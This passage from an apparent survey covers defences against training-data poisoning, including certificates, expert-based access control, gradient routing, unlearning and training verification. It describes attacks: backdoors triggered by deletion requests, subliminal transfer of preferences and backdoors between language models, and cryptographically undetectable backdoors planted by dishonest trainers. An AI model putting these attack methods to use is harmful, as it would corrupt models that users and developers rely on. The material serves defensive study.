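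*Abstract Gradient Training* states that any upper bound on the smooth sensitivity can set the noise, but for the privacy argument to hold, the bound must also change slowly from one dataset to the next. Suppose the intervals certify that a prediction withstands 50 replacements for one dataset but, because they are looser, only ten for a dataset that differs in one record. The noise would flip the answer 0.09% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second, a 400-fold difference where $\varepsilon=1$ allows a factor of 2.7. The true number of replacements a prediction withstands cannot differ by more than one between such datasets, but the number certified by loose intervals might. The paper refers to earlier work by the same group for the full privacy analysis.

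### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Another way to avoid accumulating errors is to use a model whose final state has a simple formula. A very wide network nearly has one, because each of its weights barely moves during training. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes equivalent to a method that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to its weights and averaged over random starting weights.

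This approach is attractive for graphs, such as papers linked by citations, where labels are often too scarce for voting. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting one citation graph into 80 shards gave about 40% accuracy, compared with 79% for a single model. With 281 shards, each had only about four labels for seven classes. The paper's own remedy still uses voting, but has the models generate extra labels and links for each shard.

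*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) instead certifies one wide network. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the network's prediction on a test input $t$ is

$$\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q_{ti}\Big)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training record $i$, $Q_{ti}$ is its kernel similarity to the test input, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight between 0 and a chosen limit $C$. Flipping a label also changes the best values of the $\alpha_i$, so finding the worst flips requires a mixed-integer program. In practice, this method can handle a few hundred labelled points.

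The 2026 paper on label poisoning and partition ensembles removes this difficulty by choosing a very small $C$. Every $\alpha_i$ then equals $C$ regardless of the labels, and the prediction becomes a weighted vote, much like the toy spam filter. Suppose the records that support the prediction contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, while those against it contribute 2 and 1. The total is 9. Flipping the label with weight 4 lowers the total to 1, and also flipping the one with weight 3 lowers it to −5. The prediction therefore withstands any single flip, but two flips can change it. The attacker always does best by flipping the labels with the largest supporting contributions first, so the certificate is exact and quick to compute.

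On CIFAR10, a single model of this kind kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's vote with 1,000 shards can certify at most 500. In a test on the handwritten digits 1 and 7, a single model of a related type still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the point where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

These networks are very simple. The one for CIFAR10 had one hidden layer with no non-linear step, so it could only learn a linear rule on its input features. Those features came from a separate pretrained network, which the certificate assumes to be clean. A small $C$ also limits how closely the model can fit its data, though the paper reports that accuracy remained competitive.

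For a network of finite width, the certificate is only approximate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* cites a bound on the error from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) and earlier work. With high probability, the outputs of the real network and the kernel method differ by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Going from 1,000 units per layer to 100,000 shrinks this bound only about sixfold, so a prediction near the decision boundary could still change in a real network after fewer label flips than the certificate allows.

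## Keeping data in separable parts of a model

Parameter bounds limit how far a few altered records can move a model's weights. A developer can also decide before training which weights each record may change, and switch those weights off whenever the record should have no effect. This guarantees that records altered by an attacker have no effect, however many there are, as long as all the weights they may change are off.

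### Information flow control

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on all its code, but each engineer may read only some of the repositories. The assistant could reveal code to engineers who aren't allowed to see it. Training only on code that everyone may read would avoid this but make the assistant less useful. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data into security domains, for example one per repository. A user's access policy $a$ lists the domains the user may read.

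Let $F_D(a,x)$ be the probabilities of all possible outputs for input $x$ when a user with policy $a$ queries a model trained on $D$. The model satisfies non-interference, a concept from computer security, if

$$F_D(a,x)=F_{D'}(a,x)$$

for every input $x$ and all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that have the same content in the domains listed in $a$. An engineer without access to the payroll code then gets the same answers, with the same probabilities, whether that repository contains the real code, different code or nothing. No number of questions can reveal anything about it.

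The same equation protects integrity. An attacker who controls the entire payroll repository cannot change any answer this engineer receives. The definition gives no such protection to engineers who are allowed to read that repository, and one poisoned record in it may change their answers.

Differential privacy would allow a little leakage and limit what every user can learn from the data, even users with permission to see it. It also protects single records, while the domains in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues contain 3,000 to 900,000 records each. They consider differential privacy the better choice when there are millions of domains, such as one per user, because their method trains a separate module for each domain.

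These modules, called experts, are small blocks of layers inserted into a base model already trained on public data. The base model's weights stay fixed, and each expert trains on only one domain. For each query, a gate selects the most relevant experts the user is allowed to access, three by default. With 50 domains, the developer trains 50 experts, whereas covering every possible access policy with a separate model would take about a quadrillion models.

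The gate and the rule for combining experts must not depend on forbidden data either. An ordinary gate learns from all the training data, so its choices could reveal something about a domain even if that domain's expert stays off. Tiwari and colleagues instead use a public language model to turn the user's text and each accessible domain into lists of numbers, and pick the domains whose numbers are most similar to the text's. They then weight the prediction of each chosen expert $j$ by

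$$w_j=\frac{P_j(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_i(x)}$$

where $P_j(x)$ is the probability that expert $j$ assigns to the text so far and $k$ is the number of chosen experts. An expert that predicted the text well gets more say in what comes next.

The experiments used 50 Reddit forums and 79 public code repositories as stand-ins for restricted domains. For a user with full access, perplexity was lower than with the base model alone by 38% on the forums and by 44% to 62% on code, depending on the programming language. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, without access control, lowered it by 48% on the forums and about 75% on code. But access control matters only for users with partial access, and for a user with access to just one forum, the average reduction was 11.5%, mainly because one forum seldom matches the text being predicted.

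Access control added at most 1.9% to the response time with 10,000 domains. That figure assumes three graphics processors running three experts in parallel, so the hardware cost is much higher. In the speed test, the gate could also read only 100 tokens of the user's text, compared with a default of 10,000 in the accuracy tests. Some forums were recognisable from 128 tokens, but a few required as many as 8,000. Users with short prompts would probably get less suitable experts unless they name the relevant domain.

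### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof treats the base model as fixed. If a restricted document has leaked onto the web, the base model may have learned it, and every user can receive it. Somebody must also put each document in the right domain, because a payroll file saved in a public repository becomes available to everyone.

One of the gates may break the guarantee in a less obvious way. To search faster, it sorts similar domains into clusters in advance, using all the domains. It later computes each cluster's centre from accessible domains only, a step Tiwari and colleagues include to prevent leakage. But a change to a forbidden domain could still move an accessible one into a different cluster. The gate might then choose different experts, which would change the user's answer. The simpler gate avoids this problem by comparing the text directly with every accessible domain, and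 it is fast enough for tens of thousands of domains.

Non-interference also doesn't limit what permitted users can extract. An engineer who is allowed to read a repository might get the assistant to recite it, and two engineers with different permissions can pool the answers they receive.

### Experts from different data owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure for organisations that cannot share their data. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router gives expert $i$ the score $r_i\cdot x$, where $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token and $r_i$ is a list of numbers belonging to that expert.

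Each data owner receives a copy of a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains one new expert, along with its $r_i$, beside the public expert. The public expert and the shared attention layers stay frozen. Because the public expert is a common reference point, experts that never trained together can still work together. Combining them only requires collecting the experts and their $r_i$ in one model. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its $r_i$. Nothing left in the model depends on that data, so this version satisfies non-interference by construction.

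An optional step weakens the guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and the developer tunes the whole router on these documents. The router's scores for the other experts then depend slightly on the private data, because that data determined which public documents the owner picked. Deleting the owner's expert doesn't remove this influence unless the developer also repeats the tuning without those documents. With eight experts, skipping the tuning to keep the strict guarantee lowered the average score on 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3. The public model alone scored 42.4.

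Keeping the data separate can also reduce performance. In a smaller comparison with four experts, the tuned FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 using twice the computation. A joint model trained on half the data, with the same computation as FlexOlmo, scored 46.3.

Shi and colleagues also tested how much of the mathematics data a user could extract. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from that data, generated ten continuations for each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, 1.6% from a separate model trained on the mathematics data, and 0.1% from a model not trained on it. The expert therefore made about 60 more of the 10,000 documents extractable. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially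 private training for owners with sensitive data.

### Access control with adapters and keys

Other access-control methods use smaller modules. According to *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), *AdapterSwap* trains a separate LoRA adapter for each access level and combines the permitted ones when a user asks a question. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what it means for such a model to enforce access rules correctly and proposes two measurements for testing real systems, one of which uses membership inference attacks. A good score supports a claim of separation but doesn't prove it.

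*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) trains one adapter per access policy. For example, one adapter learns from complete private documents and another from copies with names and other personal details masked. A learned gate selects the first adapter if the prompt starts with a secret token, and the second otherwise. The gate chose correctly in every test. Since it reads only the first token, a developer could in principle prove that it always chooses correctly by trying every token in the vocabulary.

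Even with a perfect gate, the method would not satisfy non-interference, because the outsiders' adapter has also trained on the private documents. Any name that the masking missed may still appear in its output. Shaaban and Elmahallawy accordingly claim a large reduction in leakage, and their claim does not cover misuse by someone who holds a valid key.

*Permit* (2026) points out that separate modules require more resources as the number of roles grows. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids training separate modules by steering a shared model's activations towards what the user may see. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model to decide whether a user has permission. Both approaches may need fewer resources to run with many roles, but if the shared weights contain restricted data, security depends on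 the model behaving correctly for every prompt.

### Steering what a record can teach

Access control requires a domain label for every document, but developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge rarely have complete labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data and still miss some hazardous text.

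Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, keeps the suspicious records but controls where the model learns from them. Training computes gradients backwards through the network, from the loss to the earliest layers. At each connection, gradient routing multiplies the signal by a number that depends on the record:

$$\frac{\widetilde{\partial}\mathcal{L}}{\widetilde{\partial} v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\widetilde{\partial}\mathcal{L}}{\widetilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

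Here $v$ is a unit in the network, the sum runs over the units $u$ that receive its output, and the tilde marks the modified gradients. If every $\alpha_{vu}$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting $\alpha_{vu}=0$ blocks learning through the connection from $v$ to $u$. For hazardous records, the developer can block learning in most of the network, so that those records mainly change one chosen region, and delete that region after training.

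Routing can also capture related text that nobody labelled, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a language model, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension. They also used routing to remove a small model's knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories had labels, routing worked better than filtering out the labelled ones.

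In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with digits 0–4 in one half and 5–9 in the other. They then used a second network, which they call a "certificate", to try to reconstruct every digit from just one half. Given the half meant for 5–9, it failed on 0–4, which suggests that this half contained little information about those digits. The certificate is not a proof, because a better network might still have found some.

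Gradient routing doesn't guarantee separation because it changes only the backward pass. On ordinary records, the chosen region still takes part in the model's predictions, so the other weights learn to work with whatever that region contains. Selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, partly fixes this:

| Training text | Reserved part active | Updates the reserved part | Updates the other weights |
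|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | yes | yes | no |
| Labelled as wanted | no | no | yes |
| Unlabelled | yes | yes | yes |

If every text had a correct label, the other weights would learn only from wanted text, with the reserved part switched off. Deleting that part would then leave a model that the content of the unwanted text had never influenced (as long as the optimiser didn't mix the gradients from wanted and unwanted text, for example by clipping them according to their combined length). This argument fails for unlabelled text, because it updates the other weights while the reserved part is active, and some of it may be unwanted. In one experiment, 75% of the wanted text was unlabelled, and wanted and unwanted text both updated the model's token embeddings.

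Shilov and colleagues therefore measured the leakage. It decreased as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, all very small by current standards. They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. To test the removal, they retrained the model on biology. It needed 92 million tokens to regain its original level, about as many as a model trained on data with biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science filtered out. After a standard unlearning method was applied to a trained model, regaining that level took only 13 million tokens. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was gone, although a more efficient retraining method could need less text.

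*Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves a result about removing a memorised example, but only for a simplified network in which one part receives gradients from that example alone and the rest receives none from it.

Later variants still share some components. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts of a mixture-of-experts model and freezes the attention layers, but both hazardous and general text update the routers. The original experts also start with hazardous knowledge, which is supposed to fade as they train without the new experts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with two adapters, one of which the developer later discards. When the method detects unwanted behaviour, it blocks the update to the adapter the developer keeps and doubles the update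 to the other. It neither blocks nor doubles updates from unwanted behaviour that it fails to detect.

### Deleting individual records

Removing an expert deletes a whole domain, but people who request deletion usually want only a few records removed. SISA (Bourtoule et al., 2021) trains one model per shard, as shard voting does, and loses accuracy for the same reason. To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. The result is what training would have produced without the record.

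With 50 equal shards, deleting one record takes a fiftieth of the computation of full training. To save more time, SISA adds each shard's data in slices and stores the model before every slice, so retraining can resume from just before the deleted record. But the benefit shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. Fifty requests spread at random over 50 shards would affect about 32 of them.

Certified removal, proposed by Guo and colleagues in 2020, allows the developer to adjust the existing weights instead of retraining. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $U$ the removal procedure and $z$ the deleted record. A survey by Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) gives the definition, which requires that, for every set $S$ of possible models,

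$$e^{-\varepsilon}\ \le\ \frac{\Pr[U(M(D),D,z)\in S]}{\Pr[M(D\setminus z)\in S]}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}$$

The adjusted model must be almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. A model trained with differential privacy and $\delta=0$ meets this requirement without any adjustment, because a single record never had much effect on it. Guo and colleagues aimed for the same guarantee with less loss of accuracy.

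Their method works for models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It moves the trained weights $\theta$ by a Newton step, which relies on the same kind of inverse-Hessian estimate as influence functions:

$$\theta'=\theta+H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the remaining records' total loss, and each record's loss includes a share of the penalty. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, and the four records have $y$ values of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Training gives their average, $w=2$. The gradient of the last record's loss there is −3, and the second derivatives of the other three losses sum to 3. The Newton step to remove the last record moves $w$ to $2-3/3=1$, exactly the value that retraining on the other three would give.

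The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. With logistic regression, it leaves a small gradient $u$ that could reveal information about the deleted record. To hide $u$, the developer adds a random term $b\cdot\theta$ to the loss during the original training. The adjusted weights are then exactly what retraining would produce with $b-u$ in place of $b$. If $b$ varies much more widely than $u$ can, deletion and retraining are almost equally likely to produce any given weights. More variation in $b$ gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but a less accurate model. The leftover gradients add up over many deletions, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

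For a deep network, this method covers only a final linear layer on fixed features, so the network that produces the features needs a separate guarantee. Removal certificates from parameter bounds are instead used to check whether the existing model's answer would be the same had it been trained without the record.

Neither kind of certificate lets an outsider confirm a deletion just by inspecting the weights. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Suppose one training step uses only record $z$, whose gradient is 2. A step that instead uses two records with gradients of 1 and 3 changes the weights identically, because those gradients average to 2. If every step that used $z$ has such a substitute, a developer who trained on $z$ could present a training log that omits it but leads to the same final weights. Unlearning is therefore a property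 of the procedure the developer ran, and proving it requires evidence about that procedure, such as an audit of training.

### Whether deletion repairs poisoning

If a developer knows every poisoned record, exact deletion produces the model that training without those records would have given. But methods for finding bad records often miss some. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer can identify only a random subset of the poisoned records.

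They added a small white patch to 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000 on CIFAR10) and labelled them all as one class. Retraining without the identified images did nothing to correct the backdoor when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. At 70%, for example, 150 poisoned images remained, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Faster methods that imitate retraining also did poorly, because they also kept training the model on the remaining poisoned images.

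Selective Synaptic Dampening, by Foster and colleagues, removed the backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks weights that matter much more for the known poisoned images than for the rest of the data. A simple trigger seems to depend on a few such weights, so a small sample of poisoned images is enough to find them. However, the repair also lowered accuracy on other CIFAR10 images by an average of about 9 percentage points from the original 90.5%.

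The same method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped half the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. No small group of weights stood out. Retraining did help here, and it helped steadily more as the developer identified more of the wrong labels. None of the methods worked well on both problems unless the developer had identified most of the bad data. The tests also assumed that no clean record was wrongly flagged and that the attacker hadn't designed the poison to resist unlearning.

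Approximate unlearning methods may fail even when every poisoned record is known. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave several of these methods the complete set, and they still failed to remove the poison's effects from image classifiers and language models. Retraining is therefore a more reliable repair for developers who can afford it, provided that very little poison remains in the training data.

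### Attacks through deletion requests

An attacker can also exploit the right to deletion. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which a backdoor stays hidden until the attacker asks the developer to delete certain records.

For example, the toy spam filter has 80 legitimate messages and 21 spam messages containing "invoice". The attacker contributes 59 messages labelled spam and 59 labelled legitimate. The count is now 139 legitimate to 80 spam, so the filter still accepts new invoices and nobody notices a change. The attacker then asks the developer to delete his 59 legitimate messages. The count becomes 80 to 80, and since ties count as spam, the filter starts rejecting invoices. The attack succeeds because the developer carries out the deletion correctly. A certificate computed before the deletion doesn't apply to the new model, so the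 developer has to compute it again.

Other attackers may only want to waste the developer's computing time. Liu and colleagues report that poisoned records can push an approximate method's error past its limit, which triggers full retraining. SISA has a similar weakness. An attacker who knows how it assigns records can place one in each of the 50 shards and then ask for all 50 records to be deleted.

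Deletion can expose the person who requested it. If an attacker can query the model before and after, a change in its answers may reveal that a particular record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this attack against SISA. Exact retraining doesn't prevent it, because the leak comes from the difference between the two models. Training both models with differential privacy would limit the leak, but the developer would then have to count the privacy loss from both.

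## What the guarantees assume and how far any defence can go

The attack that forces SISA to retrain everything works because one person can put a record into every shard. The same ability threatens any certificate whose limit is a number of records. For example, a certificate for nine insertions does not cover one person who inserts a thousand bad records, although it does cover nine people who insert one each.

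### One attacker with many records

In the tool-calling test by Ghitu and Wicker, the median prediction withstood 248 insertions or deletions in a training set of 50,000 records and 500 shards. Suppose 100 suppliers had each delivered 500 of those records. If one supplier's records fell into shards at random, they would reach about 316 shards, which is more than the certificate covers. If a record's content determines its shard, a dishonest supplier can reach all 500 by changing a word in each record until it falls into a shard he hasn't reached yet. Near-copies of a single web page can spread over many shards for the same reason.

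Assigning shards by supplier solves this problem. A dishonest supplier can then corrupt everything it delivers and still change only one of 100 votes, so a unanimous vote withstands 49 dishonest suppliers. However, each model's training data is less varied because it comes from a single supplier.

Differential privacy has the same weakness and a similar remedy. A guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.5$ per record becomes $\varepsilon=10$ for a person who wrote 20 of the records, which puts almost no limit on that person's influence. The developer can instead add up all the gradients from one person and clip the total, so that 20 records move the weights no further than one would. But if a million records come from 10,000 people, the noise is then averaged over 10,000 units instead of a million, so the same $\varepsilon$ reduces accuracy more.

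Both remedies require the developer to know who supplied each record. Narang and colleagues explicitly assume this for their consensus method, and give contracted vendors and licensed providers as cases where it holds. This assumption rarely holds for web text. Someone who posts comments on 250 websites looks like 250 sources, and someone who buys a lapsed domain inherits its former owner's reputation.

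A provenance record states where data came from and who has handled it since. Digital signatures make such records hard to forge. The supplier computes a signature from the data and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact data and that nobody has changed it since. The buyer of a lapsed domain would lack the former owner's key, so any substituted pictures would fail the check. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that trust requires unforgeable and undeniable claims of ownership over models and their training data, since nobody can hold an unknown owner accountable.

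A signature doesn't prove that the data is true or harmless. A supplier who unknowingly collects poisoned comments and signs them has proved only that he supplied them. A signature also doesn't prove that two keys belong to two people, because anyone can generate a thousand keys. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one actor who poses as several sources can manufacture the agreement their method relies on. The strength of a certificate that counts suppliers therefore depends on how hard it is to become one. Exceeding a certificate for 49 suppliers costs at least $500,000 if each supply contract costs $10,000 to win, but almost nothing if suppliers only need a free account.

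### Influence through unrelated data

A correct count of sources still isn't enough if a record can influence the model through other records. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told a language model (the teacher) that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on them. The student then often named cats as its favourite animal. This worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

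Reading the numbers would not reveal the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens, and that other researchers have passed on backdoors in the same way. The attacker may not have to generate text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects existing records by how well they agree with a biased teacher.

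Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 12.9% when there was none. The model's original rate was 8.9%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same weights.

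Later experiments count against both claims. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. They compared each student with a control group trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 percentage points over their matched controls. When they came from different model families, 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points. This effect is weak, but it occurs far more often than chance would explain. The main risk therefore comes from training a model on text from another copy of the same base model, which is a common way to produce training data.

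The voting proof still holds, because it makes no assumption about what a poisoned record contains, but developers may count the wrong records. Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into one model's training set, and another developer has that model write 10,000 training examples. The examples may look harmless, but all 10,000 may depend on the attacker's documents, and together they can end up in every shard.

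Access control and deletion don't cover influence that passes through text a model writes. If a model that has read the payroll repository writes text that somebody files as public, payroll information may reach everyone. If the remaining data includes text from an older model that learned a deleted record, retraining without that record leaves some of its influence in place. Differential privacy is the exception, since its guarantee also covers any text that the private model writes.

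The consensus method that Narang and colleagues published in July 2026 can help because it treats each supplier's whole dataset as suspect. They tested it on two datasets that both taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number sequences from a model told to prefer pandas, and the other contained sequences from a model told to prefer eagles. The final model ended 86.2% of its answers with a joke, while its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. The test is demanding because the method itself trains a fresh model on text from biased copies of the same base model.

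In another test, four models learned to classify short requests, and one, two or three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final model includes a change only if all four models move in the same direction, so a single clean dataset can block the harm. It classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in two to four of 80 answers.

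Requiring unanimity also blocks useful behaviour that one dataset lacks. When three of four datasets taught the joke, it never appeared in answers under a unanimous rule, but a rule requiring only three supporters restored it in 104 of 128 answers. In the medical test, however, a three-supporter rule let through 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three bad datasets respectively. The developer therefore has to guess how many suppliers could share a fault.

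Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who know the rule and adapt to it. The medical test also provides little evidence about independent suppliers, because the models trained on bad data differed only in their random seeds.

### A dishonest trainer

Every guarantee described so far also assumes that whoever trained the model followed the stated procedure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants instructions for guaranteeing approval by slightly changing their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

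Their first construction works on any classifier. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers as before. No feasible number of queries will let someone without the secret key find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the check.

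The second construction withstands inspection too. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through a layer of random weights and trains only what comes after. The company uses the bank's data and runs the algorithm faithfully, but draws the random weights in a way that hides a backdoor. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honest one, provided a mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer and leave open whether it extends to other training methods.

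Clean data does not protect against a dishonest trainer. A certificate from parameter bounds, for instance, assumes the same starting weights for every possible dataset, and the trainer may have chosen those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness or that several independent servers generate it together. They also show that signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

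An attacker who can only poison data is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that recognise triggers by a hidden rule instead of a fixed phrase. If the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then training on those examples is enough to produce a model that recognises triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat that training and recognise triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, training on the poisoned data will also fail to install it in the model.

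Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which may become available only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised around a secret key.

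### Proving which data a trainer used

A client or regulator could ask for proof of which data a model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol in which the trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of saved checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute, and hardware noise would prevent an exact match anyway. The verifier therefore repeats only a few segments between checkpoints and checks the rest with tests that need less compute.

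One such test relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to records it has just seen. For a record $d$ and checkpoint $W_i$, let $\mathcal{M}(d,W_i)$ be the average loss on fresh validation records minus the loss on $d$. The verifier computes how much this value rose over the segment:

$$\Delta(d,i)=\mathcal{M}(d,W_i)-\mathcal{M}(d,W_{i-1})$$

Records that the trainer used should show a larger rise than fresh ones. The verifier finds the value below which 10% of fresh records fall, then measures the share of claimed records below it. If the trainer had used none of the claimed records, about 10% of them would fall below that value. If only 4% do, the trainer skipped at most about $4/10=40\%$ of them. The trainer must also commit to the random seed and data order in advance, so that he can't choose them later to support a false account.

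These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute used for training. However, Choi and colleagues do not prove that the checks withstand every attack, and they concede that any check using much less compute than retraining is nearly certain to miss a change to a few records. If the trainer secretly added 250 poisoned documents, the claimed records would not include them. The protocol is better suited to catching a trainer who hid a large part of the training data.

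Cryptography could give stronger assurance. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and model weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed data without seeing it.

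*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a full training run still takes far too much computation for large language models. It instead proves how well a committed model performs on text that the auditor chooses after the commitment. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the proofs covered. They show how the finished model performs on the chosen text, but not which data the model was trained on. A model with a signature backdoor would almost certainly pass, because an auditor without the key can't find an input that activates the backdoor.

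Even a complete proof of training would show only that the developer used a particular dataset, not that the dataset was free of poisoned data.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Even if all these assumptions hold, there is a limit to how much poison any defence can tolerate, because an attacker who replaces enough records leaves nothing to learn the right answer from. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this limit depends on how much clean data the task requires.

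Take an input $x_0$ whose most likely correct label is $y_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of random clean records from which some learning method predicts $y_0$ with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The Lethal Dose Conjecture states that for every method and every training set of $N$ records, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess by changing an average of at most

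$$\Theta\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)\cdot N$$

records. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If the best method needs 1,000 clean records and the training set has 50,000, no defence could tolerate many more than about 50 changes. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and may both insert and remove records. The intuition is that with $N/n$ poisoned records in the set, a random sample of $n$ records contains one on average.

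Wang and colleagues prove bounds for three kinds of task. One is pure memorisation, where the labels of $m$ different inputs are unrelated. With 1,000 inputs and 50,000 records, each input appears about 50 times. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 records before it is likely to have seen a given input, and an attacker only has to alter the 50 or so records that contain it. Another task has $k$ perfectly separated groups, and the learner must find each group's label. It needs about $k$ records to do this, and changing about $N/k$ of the $N$ training records defeats any defence.

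In the remaining task, each of $k$ classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Wang and colleagues show that $n$ is at least of order $k/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small when $x_0$ is almost as close to another class centre as to its own. They also show that changing about $N\Delta/k$ records is enough to defeat any method. These results support the conjecture only if $n$ is not much larger than its minimum.

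A simple calculation suggests that $N/n$ is too low a limit when labels are very noisy. Suppose 51% of people label a picture "cat" and 49% label it "dog". A majority count needs about 4,100 labels to pick "cat" with 90% probability. With a million labels, the conjecture would put the limit at around 240 changes. But "cat" leads by about 20,000, so the attacker has to flip about 10,000 labels to change the result. The gap grows as the split gets closer to even, so multiplying $N/n$ by a fixed constant cannot close it. The conjecture fits better when a task is hard because relevant records are scarce.

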